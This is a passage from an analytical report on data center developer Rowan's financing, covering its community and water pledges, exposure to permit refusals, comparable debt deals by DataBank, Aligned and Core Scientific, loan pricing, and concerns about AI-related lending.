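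The offset is probably a small amount of water, despite the high percentage. According to Quinbrook, Cinco's closed-loop cooling will reuse the same water and need a supply only at startup. Rowan's summary doesn't include a figure for Cinco's first fill, but the mayor of Temple expects the system there to need about 2 million gallons. If Cinco needed the same, the offset would be 5 million gallons, or about 15 acre-feet (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). A farm that irrigates with two acre-feet per acre each year uses that much on about eight acres.

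The offset could still help the aquifer if farmers leave the saved water in the ground, but the aquifer gains little if they use it to irrigate more land. The authority is well placed to check this because it controls pumping rights.

Temple's mayor answered residents' concerns about water in a letter published by the city. The city uses an average of 18 million gallons a day and has rights and contracts for more than twice that, over 43,000 acre-feet a year. A first fill of 2 million gallons is less than the city uses in three hours. The mayor expects the water to circulate for 10 to 12 years, while Rowan's chief executive estimates 10 to 15.

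If these figures are right, cooling one campus won't strain Temple's water supply. But Rowan wants several campuses there, and closed-loop systems with air chillers generally use more electricity than systems that cool by evaporating water. Saving water in Temple can therefore mean burning more gas at a power plant, which may also use water.

On 17 September 2026, Rowan promised Temple $38 million for water infrastructure and the Sammons Community Center. The water money will support pipes and other works in the south of the city and a program to store water underground. The total is more than twice the city's tax break of just under $16 million for the first campus, but only about 1.3 percent of the construction loan. The timing was useful for Rowan because the last of its planned Temple buildings still needed the city council's approval in August. A city can reasonably ask a developer to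 pay for the pipes it will use, but money for a community center also gives officials a reason to approve a project they might otherwise question.

Other developers are making similar offers. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) describes how they spend money to win over communities, and a Texas Tribune headline from October 2026 puts their spending on rural Texas projects at $340 million.

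### Who pays for the grid

Rowan signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge in July 2026. Signers promise to bring or buy new power for their data centers, pay for the grid upgrades they need, and pay for capacity they reserve even if they don't use it. The pledge is meant to keep these costs off other customers' bills.

*How Rowan is Honoring the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Rowan, 2026) mostly describes what the company "supports" and "evaluates". Rowan says customers creating new demand "should help fund" the infrastructure they need, but it opposes charges it considers "duplicative or punitive". It supports minimum bills if they reflect what the utility spends. These conditions are reasonable for a company negotiating with utilities, but they leave plenty of room to argue over who should pay for a particular power line.

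Rowan's chief executive made a firmer commitment ten days later. In a letter to Texas Governor Greg Abbott on 7 August, Daitch (2026) wrote that "we pay the full cost of our electrical infrastructure." For upgrades to the wider grid, however, he promised "financial backing", which could mean a letter of credit. This would protect other customers from the cost of those upgrades if the campus were abandoned. If the project succeeds, the utility may return the letter of credit and recover part of the cost from all its customers, as Texas utilities have traditionally done with high-voltage lines.

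The pledge gives a household no obvious way to recover money from Rowan. The utility's contract with the developer is what protects households in practice, because it can require deposits and minimum payments, and state regulators can review its terms.

### Which promises are binding?

On 21 September 2026, Rowan published a Community Guarantee, which Roberts describes as pledges on transparency, water and ratepayer costs. The word "guarantee" does not in itself give residents a right to sue. Roberts asks which pledges a developer can keep when the tenant controls so much of the site, and what penalties, if any, apply if the developer breaks them.

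A county can make similar promises enforceable by writing them into a permit or a community benefits agreement, a contract between a developer and local groups or governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) analyzes eight signed agreements to help officials negotiate. Daitch told Abbott that Rowan makes "voluntary community agreements" on matters such as noise, traffic, lighting and setbacks. Once Rowan signs such an agreement, it may be legally bound to keep it.

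| Promise | What could make it binding | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Green label | The loan agreements | Lenders, using Rowan's reports |
| 250 percent water offset | A funding agreement with that target | Edwards Aquifer Authority |
| $38 million for Temple | A contract with the city | City of Temple |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Utility contracts covering the same costs | Utilities and state regulators |
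| Community Guarantee | Permit conditions or a signed agreement | Counties and residents |

Rowan's summaries leave it unclear whether the company has signed contracts for the water offset and the Temple money. The $38 million is the easiest promise to check, because the city will know whether it has received the payments. The water offset is harder to check, because someone has to estimate how much farmers would have pumped without the program.

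### Objections in Maryland and Texas

Rowan presents itself as a good neighbor in Frederick County, which paused new data center projects in July 2026. Rowan's *Frederick County Community Impact Report* (2026) opens with a note from Ron Cramer, who grew up on a local dairy farm, lived near the planned site and met the company at an open house. Cramer praises the company's openness to residents, but he is now Rowan's community affairs specialist, so his praise carries less weight than an independent neighbor's would.

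Medina County has been more welcoming. County officials approved a tax break for Cinco, and the council in nearby Lytle approved a reinvestment zone. The water offset is Rowan's main answer to worries about the aquifer. Quinbrook acknowledges that data centers strain water supplies in dry regions and says investors are paying closer attention to how much water the centers use.

Temple's city council unanimously approved the first campus in September 2025, though Rowan still needed agreements with the city and Bell County, according to Temple EDC. KXXV's *Rowan Data Center continues with community partnerships as neighbors push for transparency* reports that some neighbors want to see the utility agreements to confirm how much water and electricity the campus will use. Rowan has invited residents to raise their concerns and agreed to sponsor the family farm next door for 15 years. Publishing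 the agreements would do more than the sponsorship to answer the neighbors' question.

Daitch promised Abbott "all requested information" on ownership, public financial assistance and other matters, and said Rowan had completed the state's water use surveys. That gives Texas regulators more information, but neighbors would benefit only if the state or Rowan published it.

Texas politicians have also become less friendly to the industry. Abbott had recently promoted the state as a center of AI development, but in August 2026 he said that data center companies "dug their own grave", according to Sonnenfeld, Siegel and Henriques (2026) in *Leaders Pivoting on Data Centers Require More Than Roads, Water, and Power*. The following month, he paused data center permits pending a review of water and power, according to the Texas television station KBTX. Rowan welcomed the pause, Roberts writes. The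 pause could help Rowan if the state removes speculative rivals, but a long one would also delay Rowan's own unapproved sites.

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures that would restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count. The industry lost nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Rowan announced its $1.5 billion financing nine days after the vote, so its lenders had probably agreed to most of the terms before they knew the results.

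### How a refused permit would reach Rowan's lenders

The effect depends on when the refusal comes. If a county rejects a site that has no construction loan yet, the loss falls on Rowan's shareholders and perhaps its company-level lenders, who may have been counting on such a loan to repay them. Daitch wrote in August that Rowan had three leased campuses under construction in Texas, one more than it had announced loans for, so it may already have substantial money of its own at risk on the third.

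Construction banks avoid much of this risk by checking the main permits before they lend, but some approvals come later. At Bauxite I, 12 weeks passed between the state's stop-work order and the generator permit. If the tenant had withheld all rent for that time, interest at 7 percent on the $975 million loan would have cost about $16 million. A tenant may also have the right to leave if the delay lasts long enough.

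An outright refusal halfway through construction would be much worse. Suppose Rowan had put $140 million into a campus and the banks had paid out $300 million of their loan. If the unfinished site sold for $180 million, the banks would lose $120 million and Rowan would lose its entire contribution. The banks usually couldn't recover their loss from Rowan's other campuses.

Local votes and pauses usually apply to new projects, so they threaten Rowan's 6 GW pipeline more than its three financed campuses. These restrictions could make a finished campus more valuable, because hyperscalers would have fewer alternatives. But a lender to the company as a whole that relies on new sites for repayment would lose on many of them at once if a state stopped issuing permits. Rowan is particularly exposed to Texas, where it has two of its four active campuses and plans much of its expansion.

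## Comparable borrowing and the debt market in late 2026

Other data center companies also borrow across groups of sites, and three of their deals are useful comparisons for Rowan's $1.5 billion financing. DataBank, a Dallas company with more than 65 data centers, announced an $800 million revolving facility in June 2026. Aligned Data Centers has a $2.6 billion revolving facility backed by six of its data centers. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that now builds data centers for AI, closed a $1.125 billion bridge loan on 23 November, eleven days after Rowan's announcement. A bridge loan is a short-term loan that the borrower expects to repay with longer-term debt.

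| | DataBank | Aligned | Core Scientific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $800 million | $2.6 billion | $1.125 billion |
| Type | Revolving facility | Revolving facility | Term loan |
| Borrower | DataBank | Aligned | Apparently a subsidiary of Core Scientific |
| Security | Not stated | Six data centers | Company assets and a parent guarantee |
| Maturity | 2031 | Three years, extendable to five | 364 days |
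| Price | Not stated | Not stated | SOFR plus 3.5 points, rising to 4.75 |
| Use | General corporate purposes | Later-stage development | Equipment, energy deposits, land, early development |

SOFR is the benchmark American rate for borrowing overnight against Treasury bonds. It changes daily, and the lender adds a margin that depends on the borrower.

### DataBank: the closest structure

DataBank can use up to $200 million of its $800 million facility for letters of credit, according to Davis Polk's *DataBank $800 million corporate revolving credit facility*. The agreement also allows for another $200 million of loans, which would bring the facility to $1 billion. Cash borrowed under the facility can go toward working capital, capital spending and other corporate purposes, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Based DataBank Closes $1.45B Financing, Supports Data Center Project in Red Oak*.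 Eight banks arranged the deal, including MUFG and TD, which have both led construction loans for Rowan.

DataBank (2026) announced the facility together with a $650 million increase in the construction financing for its campus at Red Oak, Texas, and put the combined $1.45 billion in the headline. Rowan also put a combined total in the headline when it announced its two loans of September 2025. The two companies' latest headline totals are almost identical, but only 55 percent of DataBank's is company-level debt, while Rowan describes all of its November financing that way.

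DataBank keeps its project debt separate, much as Rowan does. In April, its special purpose vehicles borrowed $2 billion to build three 60 MW data centers at Red Oak, under an agreement that also lets them finance a fourth, according to Davis Polk's *DataBank $2 billion project financing of three data centers*. The extra $650 million is probably for the fourth, since it equals $10.8 million per megawatt, close to the $11.1 million for the first three. DataBank says the first three are fully leased, according to The Real Deal's *DataBank lands more than $1B boost for Red Oak data center megacampus* (2026). Because the leased buildings have their own loans, the revolving facility is available for the rest of the business.

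The two companies differ most in their sources of income. DataBank's company-level lenders can rely on income from dozens of operating sites with many customers. Rowan had one operating campus in October 2026, apparently with one tenant, so its lenders depend much more on the sites it is still developing.

### Aligned: loans against advanced projects

Aligned's lenders are insurers, pension funds and other institutions rather than banks. Commercial Property Executive's *Aligned Taps $2.6B Credit Facility for Data Center Expansion* names one of them, the asset manager PGIM. The facility mainly pays for development at the six properties that secure it, in Dallas, Phoenix and Northern Virginia. Aligned can add and remove properties over time, so it could replace a finished building that it has refinanced elsewhere with a newer project.

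Meghan Baivier, Aligned's chief financial officer, said the facility suits projects "more advanced in both leasing and capital expenditure", which these lenders find attractive. An insurer that needs steady income for its policyholders has little reason to lend against land that a county may not rezone.

This makes Aligned's facility a poor guide to Rowan's. Aligned's facility is closer to Rowan's construction loans, except that it covers several sites. Rowan apparently needs much of its company-level money before a site reaches the stage at which Aligned's lenders are willing to lend.

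### Core Scientific: the closest use

Core Scientific can spend its bridge loan on equipment, energy deposits, real estate and pre-development costs, according to CoinLab's *Core Scientific secures $1.125B loan for AI data centers* (2026). Rowan's 2025 facility was meant to cover nearly the same early costs. No more than half of Core Scientific's loan can go to projects in Pecos County, Texas.

Core Scientific drew $925 million at closing. To borrow the other $200 million, it must have at least $150 million of cash or similar funds and a stock market value of $3 billion. A fall in its share price could therefore prevent it from borrowing the $200 million even if construction was going well. Rowan isn't listed, so its lenders can't set a minimum stock market value, although they could require a minimum value for its sites.

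Core Scientific's loan starts at 3.5 percentage points over SOFR. That margin rises by a quarter point after 90 days, then by half a point after 180 days and another half point after 270. Over the full term, it would average about 4.1 points and cost roughly $38 million on $925 million, in addition to SOFR.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, a newsletter analysis of company filings, adds that Core Scientific must put money from any new debt, new equity, asset sales or tenant termination fees toward repaying the loan first. Core Scientific's chief executive expects to sell bonds for the planned projects in early 2027, which would raise the money to repay it. If the company can't sell bonds then, it will have until late November to find another lender.

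Rowan's November financing probably has a structure like DataBank's and a purpose like Core Scientific's. Whether it also has a short maturity is unknown. A loan due in 2031 would give Rowan time to wait for a delayed grid connection, but with a 364-day loan it would need new financing before many of its sites could get a construction loan.

### What sets the price of a loan for a building

The tenant's credit matters because the rent repays the debt. Blackstone's QTS sold a bond in April 2026 for a site tied to Microsoft. The bond yielded only 1.375 percentage points more than Treasury bonds, according to Treasury & Risk's *Microsoft-Tied Data Center Bond Sale* (2026). Moody's rated it Baa2, two notches above junk.

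Core Scientific also has long contracts, but its customer is CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computers and has borrowed heavily to buy them. 中财网's *Core Scientific 11亿桥贷支持AI扩张* (2026) reports that CoreWeave has signed 12-year contracts for all the sites that Core Scientific is developing. Long leases reassure lenders less if they doubt that the tenant will last the full term. Even with these contracts, Core Scientific's bonds from April traded at about 93 cents on the dollar in late November, with a yield of almost 10 percent.

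Even a strong tenant doesn't guarantee a low rate. In August, QTS sold another Microsoft-linked bond, for $3.9 billion over five years, to build a data center in Georgia. It paid 7.228 percent, according to 鲍 in *科技基建融资代价高昂，黑石QTS以垃圾债利率发行投资级债券，认购达六倍*, which cites people familiar with the deal who spoke to Bloomberg. For that bond to carry the same premium as the one in April, Treasury bonds would have needed to yield about 5.85 percent. Construction risk probably explains some of the difference, because investors in the August bond depend on QTS finishing the data center.

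Lenders charge far more when a developer has no signed lease. Fermi, which is developing a power and data center campus, has only a non-binding letter of intent from a prospective tenant. Cape Fear Advisors puts the interest rates on Fermi's loans for turbines and other power equipment at 12.3 to 16.9 percent. Turbines can at least be sold to someone else, so a lender with a claim on half-developed land might have worse security, although a cheaper site also limits how much the developer needs to borrow.

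A parent's guarantee reduces the lender's risk only as far as the parent can pay. Core Scientific guarantees its bridge loan, but the lenders still charge a higher margin than it paid in March on an earlier bridge loan. That loan, also for 364 days, had a margin of 2.5 percentage points (Core Scientific, 2026).

Subsidiaries can also guarantee their parent's debts, as some of Core Scientific's do under a credit agreement disclosed in August (Core Scientific, 2026). Such a guarantee reduces structural subordination because it gives the parent's lenders a direct claim on the subsidiary. Rowan's project companies at Bauxite, Cinco and Temple probably can't give one, because construction lenders usually forbid it. A project company that holds a site with no construction loan could give one.

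### Why chip loans are different

Loans for computer chips depend on many of the same contracts as loans for buildings, but lenders need their money back much sooner. An AI chip is scrap after twenty years, whereas a new tenant can still use a building of that age after a refit.

The rates that Cape Fear Advisors gives for chip debt show how much depends on who will pay:

| Debt | Whom the lenders rely on | Rate (percent) |
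|---|---|---:|
| CoreWeave loan of March 2026 | Meta, CoreWeave's customer | 7 |
| SpaceX equipment lease | SpaceX | 8.28 |
| CoreWeave's other recent loans | CoreWeave, as guarantor | 9 to 11 |
| CoreWeave's July 2023 loan | CoreWeave, as guarantor | 15 |

The loans that CoreWeave guarantees are more expensive, probably because lenders ask for a guarantee when the customer contract isn't strong enough by itself. Lenders were content with Meta's contract and took almost no recourse to CoreWeave. The 2023 loan is also the oldest, from a time when few lenders had experience with chips as collateral.

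SpaceX repays each part of its lease in 19 equal quarterly instalments, or over four and three quarter years. CoreWeave repays its guaranteed loans over about four and a half years, although its accounts assume that the equipment will last six. If the equipment does not last the final year and a half, CoreWeave's shareholders lose more than its lenders.

The short life makes the yearly payments large. Before interest, repaying $100 million of principal evenly takes about $21 million a year over 4.75 years, compared with $5 million a year over 20 years. A building's owner can also refinance part of the debt when the loan ends, because the building will probably still be worth something.

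Demand for the best of these loans remains strong. In early December, CoreWeave set terms on a six-year, $4.3 billion loan to buy Nvidia equipment for its Meta contract, after orders exceeded $8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips*. Rowan doesn't need this kind of debt because its customers bring their own computers, so the rates are only an indirect guide to Rowan's borrowing costs. They would matter more if Rowan leased a campus to a company like CoreWeave, which has to pay both its chip lenders and its landlord from the same customer revenue.

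### What $1.5 billion would cost each year

Rowan's interest rate is unknown. If it had drawn the full $1.5 billion, the yearly interest would be:

- $105 million at 7 percent
- $150 million at 10 percent

These rates are close to what investors demanded on two data center bonds in 2026, 7.2 percent on QTS's in August and almost 10 percent on Core Scientific's in November. Neither borrower closely matches Rowan. QTS had a Microsoft-linked site, while Rowan's company-level lenders rank behind the construction banks at the leased campuses. Core Scientific's yield reflects doubts about CoreWeave, and Rowan's customers appear to be stronger. Rowan could also be paying less than 7 percent or more than 10.

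Spread evenly over the 6 GW pipeline, the interest would be $17,500 to $25,000 per megawatt each year. A two-year delay in getting power to a 300 MW site would add $10.5 million to $15 million to Rowan's costs. The upper figure equals the security a developer would post for a site of that size in Texas at the rate regulators proposed in March.

A developer with little rent coming in may not be able to pay so much interest in cash. Some lenders let a borrower add unpaid interest to the loan, which lowers early payments but makes the debt grow. After three years without payments, $1.5 billion would become about $1.84 billion at 7 percent and $2 billion at 10 percent. Rowan's sites would have to gain at least as much value as the interest added to the debt.

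If the rate is floating, the cost also depends on SOFR. A one-percentage-point rise in SOFR would add $15 million a year in interest on the full $1.5 billion, unless Rowan had fixed its rate with swaps.

#### Unused credit and letters of credit

The actual bill could be much lower, because a borrower pays only a small fee on credit it hasn't used. For example, under its August agreement, Core Scientific pays 0.25 percent a year on unused credit and SOFR plus 1.75 points on cash it borrows. It pays 1.75 percent on letters of credit, plus a small fee to the bank that issues each letter.

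Suppose that a quarter of Rowan's $1.5 billion is for letters of credit, the same share as at DataBank, and that Rowan has drawn $700 million in cash. This mix is invented, and the fees are Core Scientific's.

| | Amount ($ million) | Yearly cost with loans at 7 percent | Yearly cost with loans at 10 percent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drawn loans | 700 | 49 | 70 |
| Unused credit | 425 | 1 | 1 |
| Letters of credit, all issued | 375 | 7 | 7 |
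| Total | 1,500 | 57 | 78 |

The total is a little over half of what Rowan would pay if it had drawn everything as cash. Rowan's fees may be higher than Core Scientific's, because a bank that issues a letter of credit for an unleased site faces the risk that the utility will claim on it. Lenders usually charge fees at the start and end of a loan as well. Core Scientific expected to pay up to $7.5 million in commitment and exit fees on its March bridge loan.

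Letters of credit could make up well over a quarter of Rowan's $1.5 billion financing. In April, QTS was asking as many as a dozen banks to guarantee about $2 billion of fees it would owe to utilities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone’s QTS Asks Banks for $2 Billion to Guarantee AI Power* (2026). At the proposed Texas rate of $50,000 per megawatt, $2 billion would secure 40 GW, more than two fifths of the Texas grid's record demand. QTS is almost certainly not planning to use that much, so its utilities must be asking for far more per megawatt than Texas regulators proposed. They may want guarantees that cover years of minimum bills. If Rowan's utilities did the same, its letters of credit could take up a large part of the financing.

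### QTS's smaller fundraising

Four days after Rowan's announcement, 金融界's *黑石旗下QTS私募融资缩水60% 仅完成约3亿美元* (2026) reported that QTS had sought $800 million in a private debt sale and raised only about $300 million. The total consisted of $100 million of seven-year notes and a $200 million five-year bank loan that the lenders had not yet priced. The short notice was compiled from public information, so its figures are second-hand, and QTS may since have raised more.

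The news stands out because QTS is one of the strongest borrowers in the industry. Treasury & Risk reported in April that QTS had raised $800 million that year in the same private market, whose buyers are mostly life insurers and asset managers. By November it could apparently sell only an eighth as much in notes.

One likely reason is that investors already hold a lot of QTS debt. QTS sold $3.46 billion of mortgage-backed bonds in November 2025, then $750 million of bonds in January and $1.95 billion in February, according to GlobalCapital's *Rapid QTS data center deal both a warning and a sign* (2026). By March, investors were repeatedly telling GlobalCapital that tenants such as Microsoft and Meta weren't reason enough to keep buying the same company's debt. Many funds limit how much they hold from one borrower, however safe it is.

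QTS still took out a $3.25 billion loan in July and sold the $3.9 billion bond in August. These bring the deals mentioned so far to $13.3 billion in ten months, excluding the April bond and the private notes. The missing $500 million is less than 4 percent of that total. QTS may also have chosen to sell less because buyers wanted too high a rate, not because they refused to lend.

QTS had meant to use the money to replace a five-year bank loan, so the shortfall doesn't mean it had to stop building. But a developer whose lenders won't refinance a loan has to repay it with money from elsewhere when it falls due, even if every tenant is paying rent.

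Rowan could run into the same limits. It had more than 40 lenders by February 2026, and some are probably close to their limit for Rowan, which has borrowed $6.6 billion for construction in 17 months. Lenders may also have limits for each tenant or owner. A bank that has financed several Amazon buildings may hesitate to finance another, and a cautious lender might count Rowan and QTS together now that Blackstone has a stake in both.

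### The Bank of England's warning

On 26 November 2026, two weeks after Rowan's announcement, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank warned that this financing was tying financial institutions more closely together, which makes stress in one place more likely to spread. It also reported that borrowing costs had risen around the world.

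The Bank of England expects large technology companies to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones report. That is around 8 percent of all bonds sold by investment-grade companies. Rowan's $1.5 billion is about half a percent of the $305 billion.

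The Bank estimates that the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. Some of these commitments support special purpose vehicles through leases, purchase agreements and guarantees. A typical one is a lease on an unfinished data center, in which the tenant promises years of rent but usually doesn't record the debt until it can use the building. That promise makes a construction bank's loan safer, but for the hyperscaler's own creditors it is another obligation the company will have to pay.

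One lender can be exposed to several of these deals. TD helped arrange DataBank's revolving facility and Core Scientific's bridge loan, and it co-led Rowan's loan at Cinco. If such a bank lost money on one developer, it might lend less to all of them. Rowan could then pay more for its next loan even if nothing had gone wrong at its own campuses.

Circular financing is easier to find among chip buyers. Cape Fear Advisors describes a $3.1 billion loan to ZanKore, in Indonesia, that is pending while Nvidia finalizes the terms of a contract covering unsold capacity. If ZanKore spends the money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia will be both selling the equipment and helping to assure lenders that its capacity will be paid for. A fall in demand for AI computing could then reduce Nvidia's sales and require it to pay for unsold capacity at the same time. Rowan has announced no such arrangement.

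Technology shares had swung wildly that month, but the Bank found that the damage to other markets was limited and that the British financial system remained resilient. It did not predict a crash, but it was mainly concerned about what would happen in a more severe shock.

### Are lenders financing real demand or lending too much?

Much of the debt is backed by signed contracts. KBRA (2026), a credit rating agency, rated QTS's $3.25 billion July loan A+ because investment-grade hyperscalers had signed leases of 15 to 20 years for all 12 data centers behind it. Occupancy across QTS's more than 100 data centers is about 99 percent, according to Simpson Thacher's *QTS Completes Inaugural Construction Rule 144A Notes Offering* (2026). In earlier property booms, by contrast, developers often built offices before finding tenants. Stack, another large developer, was seeking a loan of about $5.9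 billion in July, months after raising $2.1 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Blue Owl’s Stack seeks a $5.9bn loan*, describes developers like Stack as borrowing against their buildings and the long-term contracts that come with them.

Investors are also still eager to lend on such contracts. They ordered about $23 billion of QTS's August bond, six times the amount on sale. The average for investment-grade bonds that year was 3.8 times. But QTS managed to lower the yield by only 0.4 percentage points from its first proposal, so many of the orders probably depended on the high rate.

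Critics of the lending can still worry despite the 99 percent occupancy rate, because it covers finished buildings and most of the new debt is for unfinished ones. The value of the leases also depends on the hyperscalers' future income, and the Bank of England warned that those companies' commitments could come under strain if expectations for AI revenue fell.

Lenders are also willing to lend a lot against each lease. The $3.25 billion QTS loan ranks equally with about $4.3 billion of older debt on the same group of data centers, according to KBRA. The combined debt is $15.3 million per megawatt across the group's 493.5 MW, nearly 60 percent more than the construction debt at Temple. Lenders can justify this because the rent may be worth much more than the cost of construction. But if a tenant left when its lease ended, a competitor might be able to build a new data center for less than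 the remaining debt on the old one.

Refinancing is the most serious weakness. QTS's August bond lasts five years and Aligned's facility three to five, while the kind of leases KBRA describes last 15 to 20, so the borrower must refinance several times during a single lease. Even a lender that judged the tenant correctly may not be repaid on time if new lenders are unwilling when its loan falls due. Lending conditions can change quickly. In October 2025, DataBank more than doubled a construction facility, to $1.6 billion, at a lower rate and with more offers than it needed, according to Data Center Dynamics' *DataBank Expands Credit Facility to $1.6bn* (2025). Thirteen months later, Core Scientific was paying a full percentage point more for its bridge loan than it had in March.

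The claim that lenders are financing contracted demand is therefore strongest for construction loans with a creditworthy tenant, where the main risk is refinancing, and much weaker for money that a developer spends before it has a customer. Rowan has both kinds of debt. If the November financing mostly pays for sites without a tenant, and if Rowan had drawn all its debt in full, a little under a fifth of that debt would depend on leases Rowan has not yet signed.

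Rowan's deal is evidence that lenders were still willing to take that risk in the autumn of 2026, though they may have committed before November's worst market swings. It doesn't show whether the decision was wise. If the lenders charged about 7 percent, they treated Rowan's unleased sites almost as favorably as a Microsoft-linked building. A rate of 10 percent or more, with tight limits on each draw, would mean they charged for much of the risk that the critics describe.
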